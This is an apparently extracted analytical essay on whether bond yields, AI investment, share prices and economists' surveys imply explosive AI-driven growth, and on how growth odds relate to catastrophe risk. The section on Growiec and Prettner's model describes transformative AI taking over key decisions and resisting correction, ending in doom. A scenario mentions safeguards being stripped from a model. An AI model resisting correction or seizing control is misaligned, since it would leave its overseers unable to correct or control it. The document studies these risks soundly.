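The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made two similar bets in 2023, one with Ted Sanders and one with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan later made another with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy.

| Bet | The fast-change side wins if | Deadline | Stakes | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and others against Moll and Ho | US GDP per person is at least 15% above its previous peak | End of 2033 | $60,000 to $240,000 | 20% |
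| Barnett against Sanders | World output or energy use is over 30% above its previous peak | Start of 2043 | $1,000 to $4,000 | 20% |
| Barnett against Caplan | World output is over 30% above its previous peak | Start of 2043 | $500 to $2,000 | 20% |
| Karnofsky against Caplan | World output is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half | End of 2044 | $1,000 to $5,000 | 17% |

Barnett's bets pay out in S&P 500 shares bought in 2023, so the stakes should grow if the economy does. Caplan, in *Explosive Growth Bet*, explains that $2,000 would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett were right. Shares are a better unit than dollars, though their prices may not keep pace with output. Caplan bet against Barnett mainly because he expects regulators to hold AI back as they have held back nuclear power. He also asks how world output could "more than double in a year", but Barnett needs only 30 percent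 growth to win.

Karnofsky's bet requires much less growth than Barnett's. He wins if world output quadruples in 20 years, which takes growth of 7.2 percent a year. That is far above the usual 3 percent but below every threshold for explosive growth. He also wins if output halves, because he expects dramatic change but is unsure whether it will be good or bad. The 17 percent boundary therefore covers both boom and disaster, and can't be compared directly with the others. Caplan says in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that he will judge the result himself and try to count production that official statistics miss.

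### Why fast growth should raise interest rates

Government bonds offer evidence from far more people. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that long-term real interest rates, which are what lenders earn above inflation, would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect all public information.

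People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and would rather borrow and enjoy some of that wealth early. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save either. In both cases there are fewer lenders and more borrowers, so the real rate rises. Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σ × g

The real interest rate, r, depends on the growth rate, g, through the equation r = ρ + σg. Here ρ measures how much people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it, and σ measures how much they want to keep their spending steady over time. With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, the real rate would be 3 percent if people were certain of 2 percent annual growth, and 31 percent if they were certain of 30 percent.

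When Chow and colleagues made the argument, the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6 percent. In the data they examined, from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, real rates had never exceeded 5 percent, and higher rates had tended to precede faster growth. The real rate on ten-year US bonds was also 1.6 percent. At that rate, a straight line fitted to those data predicted growth of 2.6 percent a year over the following decade, almost the same as the economists' median forecast in the survey by Karger's team.

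### Why a small chance has a small effect

Because explosive growth is uncertain, putting average growth into the Ramsey rule gives too high an interest rate. Suppose investors see a 20 percent chance of 30 percent growth for the next 30 years, and an 80 percent chance of 2 percent growth. Average growth is 7.6 percent, for which the Ramsey rule gives a real rate of 8.6 percent, but the correct rate on a 30-year bond is about 3.8 percent.

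The difference arises because investors value a bond by what its payment will be worth to them in each future. In the fast one they are 2,600 times as rich after 30 years, and the payment is worth almost nothing. Nearly all the bond's value comes from the slow future. The chance of fast growth therefore lowers the bond's price by about a fifth, which, spread over 30 years, adds about 0.75 percentage points a year to the return. In general,

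rise in the real rate ≈ −ln(1 − P) / T

where P is the probability that explosive growth or extinction comes in time to make the payment worthless, and T is the length of the bond in years.

Chow and colleagues used a fuller model in which transformative AI has some probability of arriving each year. Once it arrives, it has a 15 percent chance of causing extinction and otherwise leads to 30 percent growth.

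| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

Whether transformative AI causes extinction makes little difference to the model's real interest rate. With a 45 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043, the rate is 5.8 percent if the AI never causes extinction and 6.3 percent if it always does. An earlier version of *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, calls the two outcomes "bliss" and "doom". Both make an extra dollar worthless, so bond prices can't distinguish them. Even a high real rate would therefore not be clear evidence of fast growth.

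### Real rates in 2026

Real rates have risen a good deal since Chow and colleagues wrote. The 30-year rate averaged 2.66 percent in April 2026 (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026) and was about 2.95 percent on 24 September (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026). The ten-year rate was 2.95 percent on 3 December (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026).

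The 30-year rate has risen by about 1.4 percentage points since the end of 2022. If AI caused the whole rise, the approximate formula would give a 34 percent chance of explosive growth or extinction within 30 years. That probability is large but spread over three decades, and real rates are still far too low to imply a 50 percent chance by the early 2030s.

AI probably caused only part of the rise. Strategists at the bank ING estimate that AI explains about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields, mostly through expectations of growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They consider inflation and government deficits more important. If AI also explained a fifth of the rise in the real rate since 2022, it would have added about 0.3 percentage points, and the implied chance would fall to 8 percent.

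Other analysts disagree about why yields rose. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, finds that most of the rise in ten-year yields between February and September was in real rates, so fear of inflation can't explain much of it. Phillips (2026), in *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive*, cites a measure on which stronger growth expectations were the main cause. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links the rise to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. Such borrowing can raise rates even if lenders don't expect to become richer.

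Robin Brooks blames the budget deficit for pushing up yields. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), he examines a week in November when AI shares fell because investors feared tighter rules on data centres. If AI had been pushing yields up, yields should have fallen that week, but they hardly moved. This is useful evidence against a large AI effect, though it comes from a single week. Investors could also have cut their forecasts of technology profits without changing their view of growth over 30 years.

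### How bonds respond to new models

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi run a more systematic test, examining bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if good news about AI raised expected growth. Most of the fall came around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI sooner.

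In the simplest version of the model, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. These figures are hard to take literally, because thirty lasting changes of that size would have cut expected growth by about 1.5 points over a period when long-term real rates rose. The falls in rates around releases may have faded later, or something other than growth expectations may have caused them.

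Several explanations allow yields to fall while expected growth rises:

- Workers who fear that AI will replace them may buy safe bonds. In Caleb Maresca's model, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises, the safe real rate falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 percent.
- AI may make government debt safer, because a faster-growing economy can repay it more easily. Howard Kung and James Paron explore this idea in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*.
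- The gains may go to wealthy people who save most of what they earn, which would raise the demand for safe assets.

Small changes in assumptions can reverse the prediction. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) found that competition for wealth before AI takes over work would raise interest rates substantially. A year later, Maresca found that AGI could lower them. The type of AI also seems to matter. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) compares models that anyone can download with models that companies keep private. Yields rose around releases of the open models and fell around releases of the closed ones, which no simple link between AI progress and interest rates would explain.

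Chow and colleagues anticipate the objection about inequality and reply that rich investors have more influence on prices, so future winners who want to spend early should still push interest rates up. This is persuasive if the winners already know who they are, but less so if most people fear being among the losers and save as a precaution.

Real interest rates are better evidence against near-certain explosive growth within a few years than against a moderate chance of it. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that investors may be wrong, in which case people who expect transformative AI soon could profit by betting against long-term bonds. Such a bet at the end of 2022 would have gained when rates later rose, whether or not AI contributed much to the rise.

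### The productivity jump behind AI investment

Companies' spending suggests higher odds of fast growth than bonds do. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) ask how productive AI must have become to justify such spending. They use company forecasts of $755 billion for 2026 and their own estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027.

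They start from the companies' capital in 2022. If a quarter of it wears out each year and $155 billion just replaces that, the total is $620 billion. In their model, firms want capital in proportion to productivity, so if productivity becomes m times as high, they want m times as much capital. From 2024 to 2027 they must build up to that level and replace what wears out along the way, while spending $2,452 billion in total:

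620 × (1.75m − 0.75) = 2,452

Solving for m gives about 2.7, so the firms are investing as if AI had made their sector 2.7 times as productive. With a smaller increase, the investment would lose money.

The estimate for 2027 makes up almost half of the total, and no company has given formal guidance for that year. But even if spending in 2027 only matched 2026, the jump would still be about 2.4 times. The jump also applies only to the AI sector, which made up about 3 percent of the economy before the jump.

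### From one jump to three scenarios

Wachter and Wachter next suppose that more jumps of the same size may follow, with a 50 percent chance in 2029 and another 50 percent chance in 2030. This gives three possible outcomes.

| | Moderate | Transformative | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further jumps by 2030 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| AI sector's share of output | 8.0% | 19.0% | 38.7% |
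| GDP gain from AI | 5.4% | 19.7% | 58.2% |
| Extra growth per year, 2024–2030 | 0.8 points | 2.6 points | 6.8 points |

The last row uses compound growth. The paper instead divides each total gain by seven, which gives yearly figures of 0.8, 2.8 and 8.3 percent. Its introduction puts the gain in the singularity scenario at about 40 percent, but the detailed results and the conclusion both give 58 percent.

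Only the moderate scenario counts as modest growth, so these weights give modest growth a 25 percent probability. But the weights come from an assumed 50 percent chance of a jump each year. Wachter and Wachter chose that figure because it expresses the greatest uncertainty about whether a jump will happen, and because published forecasts of advanced AI vary widely. With a 10 percent chance each year instead, the moderate scenario would have a probability of 81 percent and the singularity scenario 1 percent. The average GDP gain would fall from 26 percent to 8.5 percent, without any change in the investment data.

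The same caution applies to comparisons with the 2026 bet. In the singularity scenario, the AI sector would make up about 15 percent of the economy when the last jump came, and its output would more than double that year. MacAskill's side would probably win the bet in that case. The scenario's 25 percent probability is above the bet's 20 percent boundary, but it is only the product of two probabilities of 50 percent.

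### What share prices add

For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter infer the chance of further jumps from the stock market. In May 2026, a year's dividends on the S&P 500 came to about 1.06 percent of its price. Investors accept such a low payout if they expect dividends to grow. The standard formula is

expected dividend growth = required return − dividend yield

They calculate the required return by adding an assumed 5 percent premium for the risk of holding shares to the 2.7 percent that 30-year inflation-protected bonds then paid, and rounding up to 8 percent. Subtracting the dividend yield leaves growth of about 7 percent a year. Each jump raises AI productivity by 169 percent, so a 4 percent chance of a jump each year gives average growth of about 7 percent.

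The 4 percent is the probability of a jump in a given year, not a growth rate. At those odds, there is a 44 percent chance of no jump in 20 years. Starting from the moderate scenario, AI adds an average of 30 percent to GDP by 2050, or about one percentage point a year. Starting from the singularity scenario, it adds 231 percent.

This estimate is based on data, but also on some generous assumptions. It attributes all dividend growth to AI, although dividends grew before AI too. If two of the seven points came from ordinary growth, the yearly chance of a jump would be about 3 percent. Companies also return money to shareholders by buying back shares, so dividends alone understate the payout and make the growth investors expect look higher than it is.

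| Part of the calculation | Basis |
|---|---|
| First jump of about 2.7 times | Inferred from investment, assuming that firms break even |
| Size of later jumps | Assumed equal to the first |
| 50% chance in each of 2029 and 2030 | Assumed |
| Scenario weights of 25, 50 and 25% | Follow from the assumed 50% |
| 4% yearly chance after 2030 | Inferred from share prices, with an assumed risk premium |

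### Why the safe rate barely rises

Wachter and Wachter's results suggest a reply to the interest-rate argument. They calculate the real rate on a perfectly safe bond when there is a 4 percent chance of a jump each year. Assuming a risk aversion of 3, which means that people dislike risk fairly strongly, the rate is 3.63 percent without AI, 3.81 percent with the AI sector at its moderate size, and 4.18 percent at its singularity size. Even if AI made up the whole economy, the rate would be only 4.16 percent.

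In that last case, the possible jumps add about 3.7 percentage points a year to expected growth, and the Ramsey rule with σ at 1 would raise the real rate by the same amount. The actual rise is about half a point because the extra growth is so uncertain. People still want savings in case they don't become rich, and their demand for safe bonds holds the rate down. They also demand a higher return on shares, which pay off best when everyone is already rich, so the extra return on shares over safe bonds rises by about three points.

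The reply depends on how much people dislike risk. Chow and colleagues also allowed for uncertainty, but they used preferences equivalent to a risk aversion of 1. With that value, rates in Wachter and Wachter's model rise by almost two percentage points if AI makes up the whole economy. Economists usually need much higher risk aversion to explain why shares have paid so much more than bonds, so the smaller effect is plausible. But the calculation leaves out the 50 percent chances in 2029 and 2030, which would push rates up more for bonds covering those years.

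Faster growth could also hide the rise in the safe rate. If AI added two points to the US growth rate, government debt after 30 years would be about 45 percent smaller relative to GDP than otherwise. Lenders would worry less about default and accept a lower yield, which Wachter and Wachter estimate could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of the increase. An observed real rate of 3 percent is therefore compatible with a good chance of large gains from AI, but it doesn't confirm that investors expect them.

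### If investors are wrong

Investment reflects what managers believe, and managers can be wrong. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. The AI buildout is already larger relative to the economy. It is forecast to reach 2.4 percent of GDP in 2026, while the telecommunications buildout peaked at about 1.5 percent. If customers won't pay enough for AI, the jump of 2.7 times never happened, and spending could collapse, as many economists fear.

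Companies may also overspend without being too optimistic about the technology. If each expects to win most of the market, together they will build more than the market can use. Wachter and Wachter test this by repeating the calculation for each company as if it were the only one. The implied jump is 2.0 times for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. Rivalry alone therefore doesn't explain the spending. But if some of the companies fail, the economy will end up with less working capital and smaller gains than the scenarios assume.

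Share prices can be a poor guide to the odds even when investors make no mistake. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote under the direction of an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, treats AI shares as insurance. Someone who might lose a job to AI can buy shares in the companies that would profit from it, and may pay a high price for them even if losing the job is unlikely. Investors would then require a lower return on those shares than Wachter and Wachter assume. If they required 6 percent instead of 8 from the market as a whole, expected dividend growth would be about 5 percent and the yearly chance of a jump about 3 percent.

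A bubble also wouldn't rule out large gains from AI. American railway companies eventually abandoned about 63 percent of their track, but mostly decades after the boom, when cars and motorways replaced trains. Income per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. AI hardware lasts only about four years, though, so companies that build too early can't wait decades for demand to catch up.

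## Whether ordinary growth means that institutions and conventional hazards persist

Ordinary growth does not imply that today's institutions will keep working or that today's dangers will remain the main ones. The economy can grow at 2.5 percent a year while AI changes who works, who owns the wealth and how easily someone can start an epidemic. Growth forecasts are also very weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

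### Four combinations of AI and growth

AI may be weak or strong, and growth may be slow or fast, which gives four possible futures. In the table, slow growth means less than about 4.6 percent a year, close to the upper limit of modest growth. AI counts as strong if it reaches at least the moderate scenario in the survey by Karger and colleagues, in which it can do almost any freelance programming job that takes up to a week.

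| | Slow growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak AI** | AI is a useful tool and old trends continue (39%) | Something other than AI causes a boom (about 0%) |
| **Strong AI** | AI can do much of people's work, but the economy absorbs it slowly (51%) | AI transforms the economy (10%) |

The percentages in the table are rough estimates from the economists' answers. On average, the economists gave weak AI a 39 percent chance and strong AI a 61 percent chance, and their pooled distribution puts a 10 percent chance on growth above 4.6 percent in the late 2020s. The table assumes that growth this fast happens only with strong AI, which leaves 51 percent for strong AI with slower growth. If some of the fast growth came with weak AI, the 51 percent would be higher.

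Most of the probability that these economists give to slow growth, at least 51 of 90 points (57 percent), is for futures with strong AI.

The result depends on where the line between weak and strong AI is drawn. If only the rapid scenario counted as strong, only about one in nine slow-growth futures would include strong AI, because economists give that scenario a 14 percent probability. But they forecast that even rapid progress would usually come with slow growth, with three-quarters of their pooled probability in that scenario below 4.7 percent a year.

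### What economists expect to stay the same

Karger and colleagues also asked about work, income, wealth and life satisfaction. The table gives the economists' median forecasts for 2050.

| | Latest figure (2023–2025) | 2050, slow AI progress | 2050, unconditional | 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
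| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $91,864 | $93,175 | $100,000 |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 59.2% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Labour's share of output | 55.5% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 73.1% | 75% | 80% |

The first three rows are the best evidence for continuity. Unemployment of 6 percent is ordinary for the United States, life satisfaction hardly changes, and the typical household is better off with faster AI progress than without it. Superforecasters expect life satisfaction of 7.0 in 2050 whatever happens to AI.

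Karger and colleagues write that existing institutions may cope by gradually adjusting current policies if AI progress is slow. Korinek and colleagues similarly expect institutions to need only small changes if AI's economic effects are modest. Both statements are reasonable, but neither is about growth alone. The first applies to slow AI progress, which economists give a 39 percent chance. They give slow growth about a 90 percent chance, so using that figure as the probability that incremental policy will be enough would more than double the estimate.

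### Strain with growth of only 3.5 percent

Unemployment is a poor measure of how much work changes, because it counts only people who are looking for a job. In the economists' forecasts for rapid progress, the employed share of adults falls from about 60 to 52 percent by 2050, while unemployment rises by only two percentage points.

Ageing explains part of the projected fall in labour force participation. To separate out AI's effect, Karger and colleagues compare two scenarios. Participation was 62 percent in February 2026. By 2050 it falls by 7.0 points with rapid AI progress and by 2.8 points with slow progress, so AI accounts for roughly 4.2 points. In an adult population of 270 million, that is about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million lost jobs. The estimate is rough because the two scenarios could differ in other ways.

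Growth in the same scenario is 3.5 percent a year, a rate the United States has reached before. Karger and colleagues point out that the other changes also have precedents. Labour force participation was this low before most women had paid jobs, and the richest tenth last held 80 percent of wealth in the late 1930s. These comparisons are less reassuring than they look. Many adults outside the labour force in the 1950s lived with an earner and had never expected a career, so people who lose careers to AI would be in a very different position even at the same participation rate.

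The gains would also be uneven. Median household income would grow by about 0.8 percent a year between 2023 and 2050, far more slowly than the economy. Labour's share of output would fall by nearly a fifth, so taxes on wages would raise about a fifth less relative to GDP unless rates went up. But because the economy would be larger, the survey's medians together imply that total labour income in 2050 would still be about 12 percent higher with rapid progress than in the unconditional forecast. A government could therefore pay for today's programmes, but it would probably have to tax capital more.

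Economists also think a large departure from the past is more likely in labor force participation than in growth. With rapid AI progress, they give about a 14 percent chance that participation will be below 45 percent in 2050, compared with a 5 percent chance of double-digit growth. Computer scientists on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel were more pessimistic about participation. In February 2026, their median forecast with rapid progress was 50 percent, and a quarter of them expected 30 percent or less. A country where fewer than a third of adults work would need new ways to distribute income, whatever its growth rate.

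### Economists and the public on policy

Karger and colleagues asked respondents whether the United States should adopt six policies, with at most minor changes. Five of them are below.

| Policy | Support among economists | Support among the public |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining worth up to $25,000 a year for displaced workers | 72% | 79% |
| More generous unemployment insurance for displaced workers | 62% | 64% |
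| Basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult | 37% | 48% |
| A tax on heavy use of electricity for AI | 31% | 55% |
| A guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | 14% | 57% |

Economists and the public both like retraining and unemployment insurance, which extend existing programmes. They differ most over the job guarantee, which the public is four times as likely to support. Economists reject it even though they expect it to raise labour force participation the most of the six policies. They oppose basic income partly because they expect it to discourage work and partly because a 15 percent sales tax would pay for it.

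The public's unconditional growth forecasts are close to the economists', so different expectations about growth can't explain a gap this large. People can agree that the economy will grow by about 2.5 percent a year and still disagree about whether its institutions should change. The question didn't specify an AI scenario. Some respondents predicted that basic income would become inevitable if AI progress were rapid, and several economists doubted that retraining could keep up with automation in that case.

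### Nobody has asked economists about institutions directly

No survey appears to have asked economists how likely courts, elections, public administration or international agreements are to keep working much as they do now. Karger and colleagues came closest by asking how likely the six policies were to become law by the end of 2026. Economists' median answers ranged from less than 1 percent for basic income and the job guarantee to 15 percent for a large federal AI programme. The economists thus expected slow legislation, which could mean either that institutions are stable or that they react too late.

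Surveys of AI specialists come closer to the subject but don't give probabilities. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed a panel on European AI governance about risks to democratic societies. Of the panellists, 55 percent were worried about concentration of power, 46 percent about disinformation and 32 percent about economic disruption. If the panel is right, the main threats to democracy could grow without any change in GDP. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a larger study of 272 experts, includes similar comments, such as that personalised misinformation could undermine shared reality and weaken political processes. People who work on AI governance may be unusually alert to such risks, so these answers are better evidence about what could go wrong than about how likely it is.

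*The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, concludes that "there is no business-as-usual scenario", because even widespread use of current AI would change work and culture. This looks too strong given its own mildest scenario, in which AI reaches technical limits and businesses adopt it over years. In one ending, people have time to adapt and AI becomes "just another tool". In the other, a late improvement spreads to a freely available model, a group removes the model's safeguards, and automated attacks cripple small companies and city governments. Trust in digital news erodes, and NATO and the EU expand their existing cyber-defence bodies.

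The endings show that institutions can come under severe strain without an economic boom, but because they are invented, they can't show which outcome is more likely. The scenario also assumes that AI progress levels off by late 2026, which hasn't happened.

### Why growth forecasts say little about catastrophe

A small chance of catastrophe, like a small chance of explosive growth, has little effect on a median growth forecast. If an economist with a median forecast of 2.5 percent for the late 2040s adds a 5 percent chance that humanity will be extinct by then, and counts extinction as the worst possible growth outcome, the median falls only to about 2.4 percent.

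Many forecasters probably leave out such outcomes. Forecasting platforms reward accuracy, but no one would be alive to be scored after human extinction, so forecasters lose nothing by predicting survival. One economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues did mention that rapid AI progress might lead to large-scale conflict, bioweapon misuse or a loss of control that destroyed most of civilisation, "reducing GDP growth to 0". The survey had no question about how likely this was.

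Economic models often exclude catastrophe by design. Korinek and colleagues leave out catastrophic risks and politics, and say that either could matter in any of their three scenarios. Their modest scenario, with 2.4 percent growth, has no wars only because the model can't produce them.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put growth and extinction in the same model. They start with four questions about transformative AI, which they define as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people:

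- Does it arrive? (probability p₁)
- If so, does it take over the main decisions from people? (p₂)
- If so, do its goals conflict with human welfare from the start? (p₃)
- If not, does it resist correction when its goals later turn out to be wrong? (p₄)

If it never arrives, the world gets "more of the same", with at most a moderate rise in growth. If it arrives but people stay in charge, growth is faster but not explosive, because slow human decisions hold the economy back. An explosion requires a takeover, and so does extinction or permanent loss of human control, which has the probability

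p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The formula shows why the probability of growth and the probability of catastrophe can differ. Growiec and Prettner illustrate it with several sets of probabilities, none of which they present as a forecast. The table gives the probability of each of the four outcomes for three of these sets.

| p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | More of the same | Faster growth, people in charge | Explosive growth, humanity thrives | Doom |
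|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 19% |
| 100%, 30%, 30%, 50% | 0% | 70% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| 100%, 80%, 10%, 10% | 0% | 20% | 65% | 15% |

The probability of doom is between 15 and 20 percent in every row, but the probability of "more of the same" ranges from 0 to 50 percent and that of a happy explosion from 6 to 65 percent. A forecaster's odds of catastrophe can't be inferred from their growth odds alone.

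In this model growth explodes only after a takeover, so if AI killed everyone at that point, the statistics up to then would show ordinary or moderately faster growth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, puts the chance of doom above 95 percent, but someone that pessimistic could still forecast ordinary growth for every year before a sudden extinction. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* with a chart of world income per person up to 2050, which includes a path for human extinction alongside paths for modest and explosive growth.

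The claim that explosive growth requires a takeover is debatable. Growiec and Prettner argue that management, politics and military command are tasks like any others, so they become the bottleneck if people keep doing them. But people could set broad goals and let AI handle the details, which might remove most of the delay. In their model, AI also has no chance of causing extinction without a takeover. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that the model omits accidents and deliberate misuse, so someone could use an ordinary AI tool to design an epidemic in the branch they call "more of the same".

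### Nuclear war, pandemics and climate change

Nuclear weapons, pathogens and greenhouse gases will still exist if growth stays ordinary. Growiec and Prettner cite two estimates that suggest how much risk these hazards might add. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, with about 3 points from AI. The philosopher Toby Ord's figure is about 17 percent, with about 10 points from AI. In both estimates, other causes account for roughly 40 percent of the total risk, although the totals differ by a factor of about three.

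These dangers may change with growth. Growiec and Prettner use an equation from earlier work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, in which the yearly risk of extinction is

m = constant × C^ε / H^β

where C is consumption, H is spending on safety, and ε and β measure how strongly each affects the risk. They give nuclear war, bioweapons and climate change as examples of dangers that could mount as the economy grows. With ε at 1 and no extra spending on safety, the yearly risk doubles whenever consumption does, which takes 35 years at 2 percent growth and about 7 years at 10 percent. Richer societies may also spend more on safety, however, so the risk could rise for a while and then fall. Slow growth would delay the increase, but it would also delay the point at which people could afford to reverse it.

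Climate change fits this pattern fairly well. O'Neill and colleagues argue that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment, because people tend to produce and consume more as efficiency improves. They may underestimate how much advanced AI could improve clean energy, but their argument suggests that modest growth would leave climate change closer to its present course.

Engineered pandemics are harder to classify, because AI might make them easier to cause even if it did little for GDP. The economist who warned of bioweapon misuse was describing a world of rapid AI progress. The think-tank scenarios include a counterargument. In their calm ending, AI never produces a new bioweapon, because specialised models still can't predict the effects of specific viral mutations and suppliers of biological materials have become more careful. The first reason becomes weaker as AI improves,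 but better screening by suppliers would still help. None of these sources measures how much AI helps an attacker, and AI could also speed up vaccines and detection.

Even a moderate effect of AI on risk would change how much of the danger lies in futures with strong AI. If 57 percent of slow-growth futures have strong AI, and strong AI doubles the risk of an engineered pandemic, those futures would account for 73 percent of the slow-growth pandemic risk. If strong AI halved the risk instead, they would account for 40 percent. Pandemics would remain a danger in both cases, but policies designed for a world without powerful AI might be the wrong ones.

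### How much of a conventional hazard falls in ordinary-growth futures

An illustrative calculation shows how growth odds affect the importance of a conventional hazard. It uses these assumptions:

- The calculation covers 50 years, and each disaster does the same harm whenever it happens.
- In ordinary-growth futures, the yearly risk h stays constant for all 50 years.
- In fast-growth futures, the risk is the same for 15 years and then disappears, because AI has either made people safe from the hazard or caused a catastrophe of its own.

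The chance of at least one disaster in n years is 1 − (1 − h)^n. If ordinary growth has the weight w, its share of the hazard's expected harm is

w × P₅₀ / (w × P₅₀ + (1 − w) × P₁₅)

where P₅₀ and P₁₅ are the chances of disaster over 50 and 15 years.

The table uses two yearly risks. The first, 0.03 percent, is roughly the Metaculus forecast's 2 percentage points for causes other than AI, spread evenly over the years to 2100. The second, 1 percent, is an assumed figure for a terrible disaster that falls far short of extinction.

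| Assumed weight on ordinary growth | Share of harm in ordinary-growth futures, h = 0.03% | Overall chance of disaster, h = 0.03% | Share of harm in ordinary-growth futures, h = 1% | Overall chance of disaster, h = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 0.7% | 41% | 19% |
| 50% | 77% | 1.0% | 74% | 27% |
| 80% | 93% | 1.3% | 92% | 34% |
| 95% | 98% | 1.4% | 98% | 38% |

The yearly risk largely determines how likely a disaster is, but it hardly affects the share of expected harm that occurs in futures with ordinary growth. Raising the risk from 0.03 to 1 percent changes that share by at most four percentage points. The probability assigned to ordinary growth affects the share much more, but even if that probability is only 50 percent, about three-quarters of the expected harm occurs in those futures.

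That result comes mostly from the assumption that the hazard lasts 50 years in ordinary-growth futures and 15 in fast-growth ones. If it lasted equally long in both, at the same yearly risk, the share would equal the weight. AI could also make the hazard worse. If the yearly risk were five times as high during the 15 years in fast-growth futures, the share at a weight of 80 percent would fall from about 93 to about 73 percent. At a weight of 50 percent, it would fall to about 40 percent, so most of the harm would occur in fast-growth futures.
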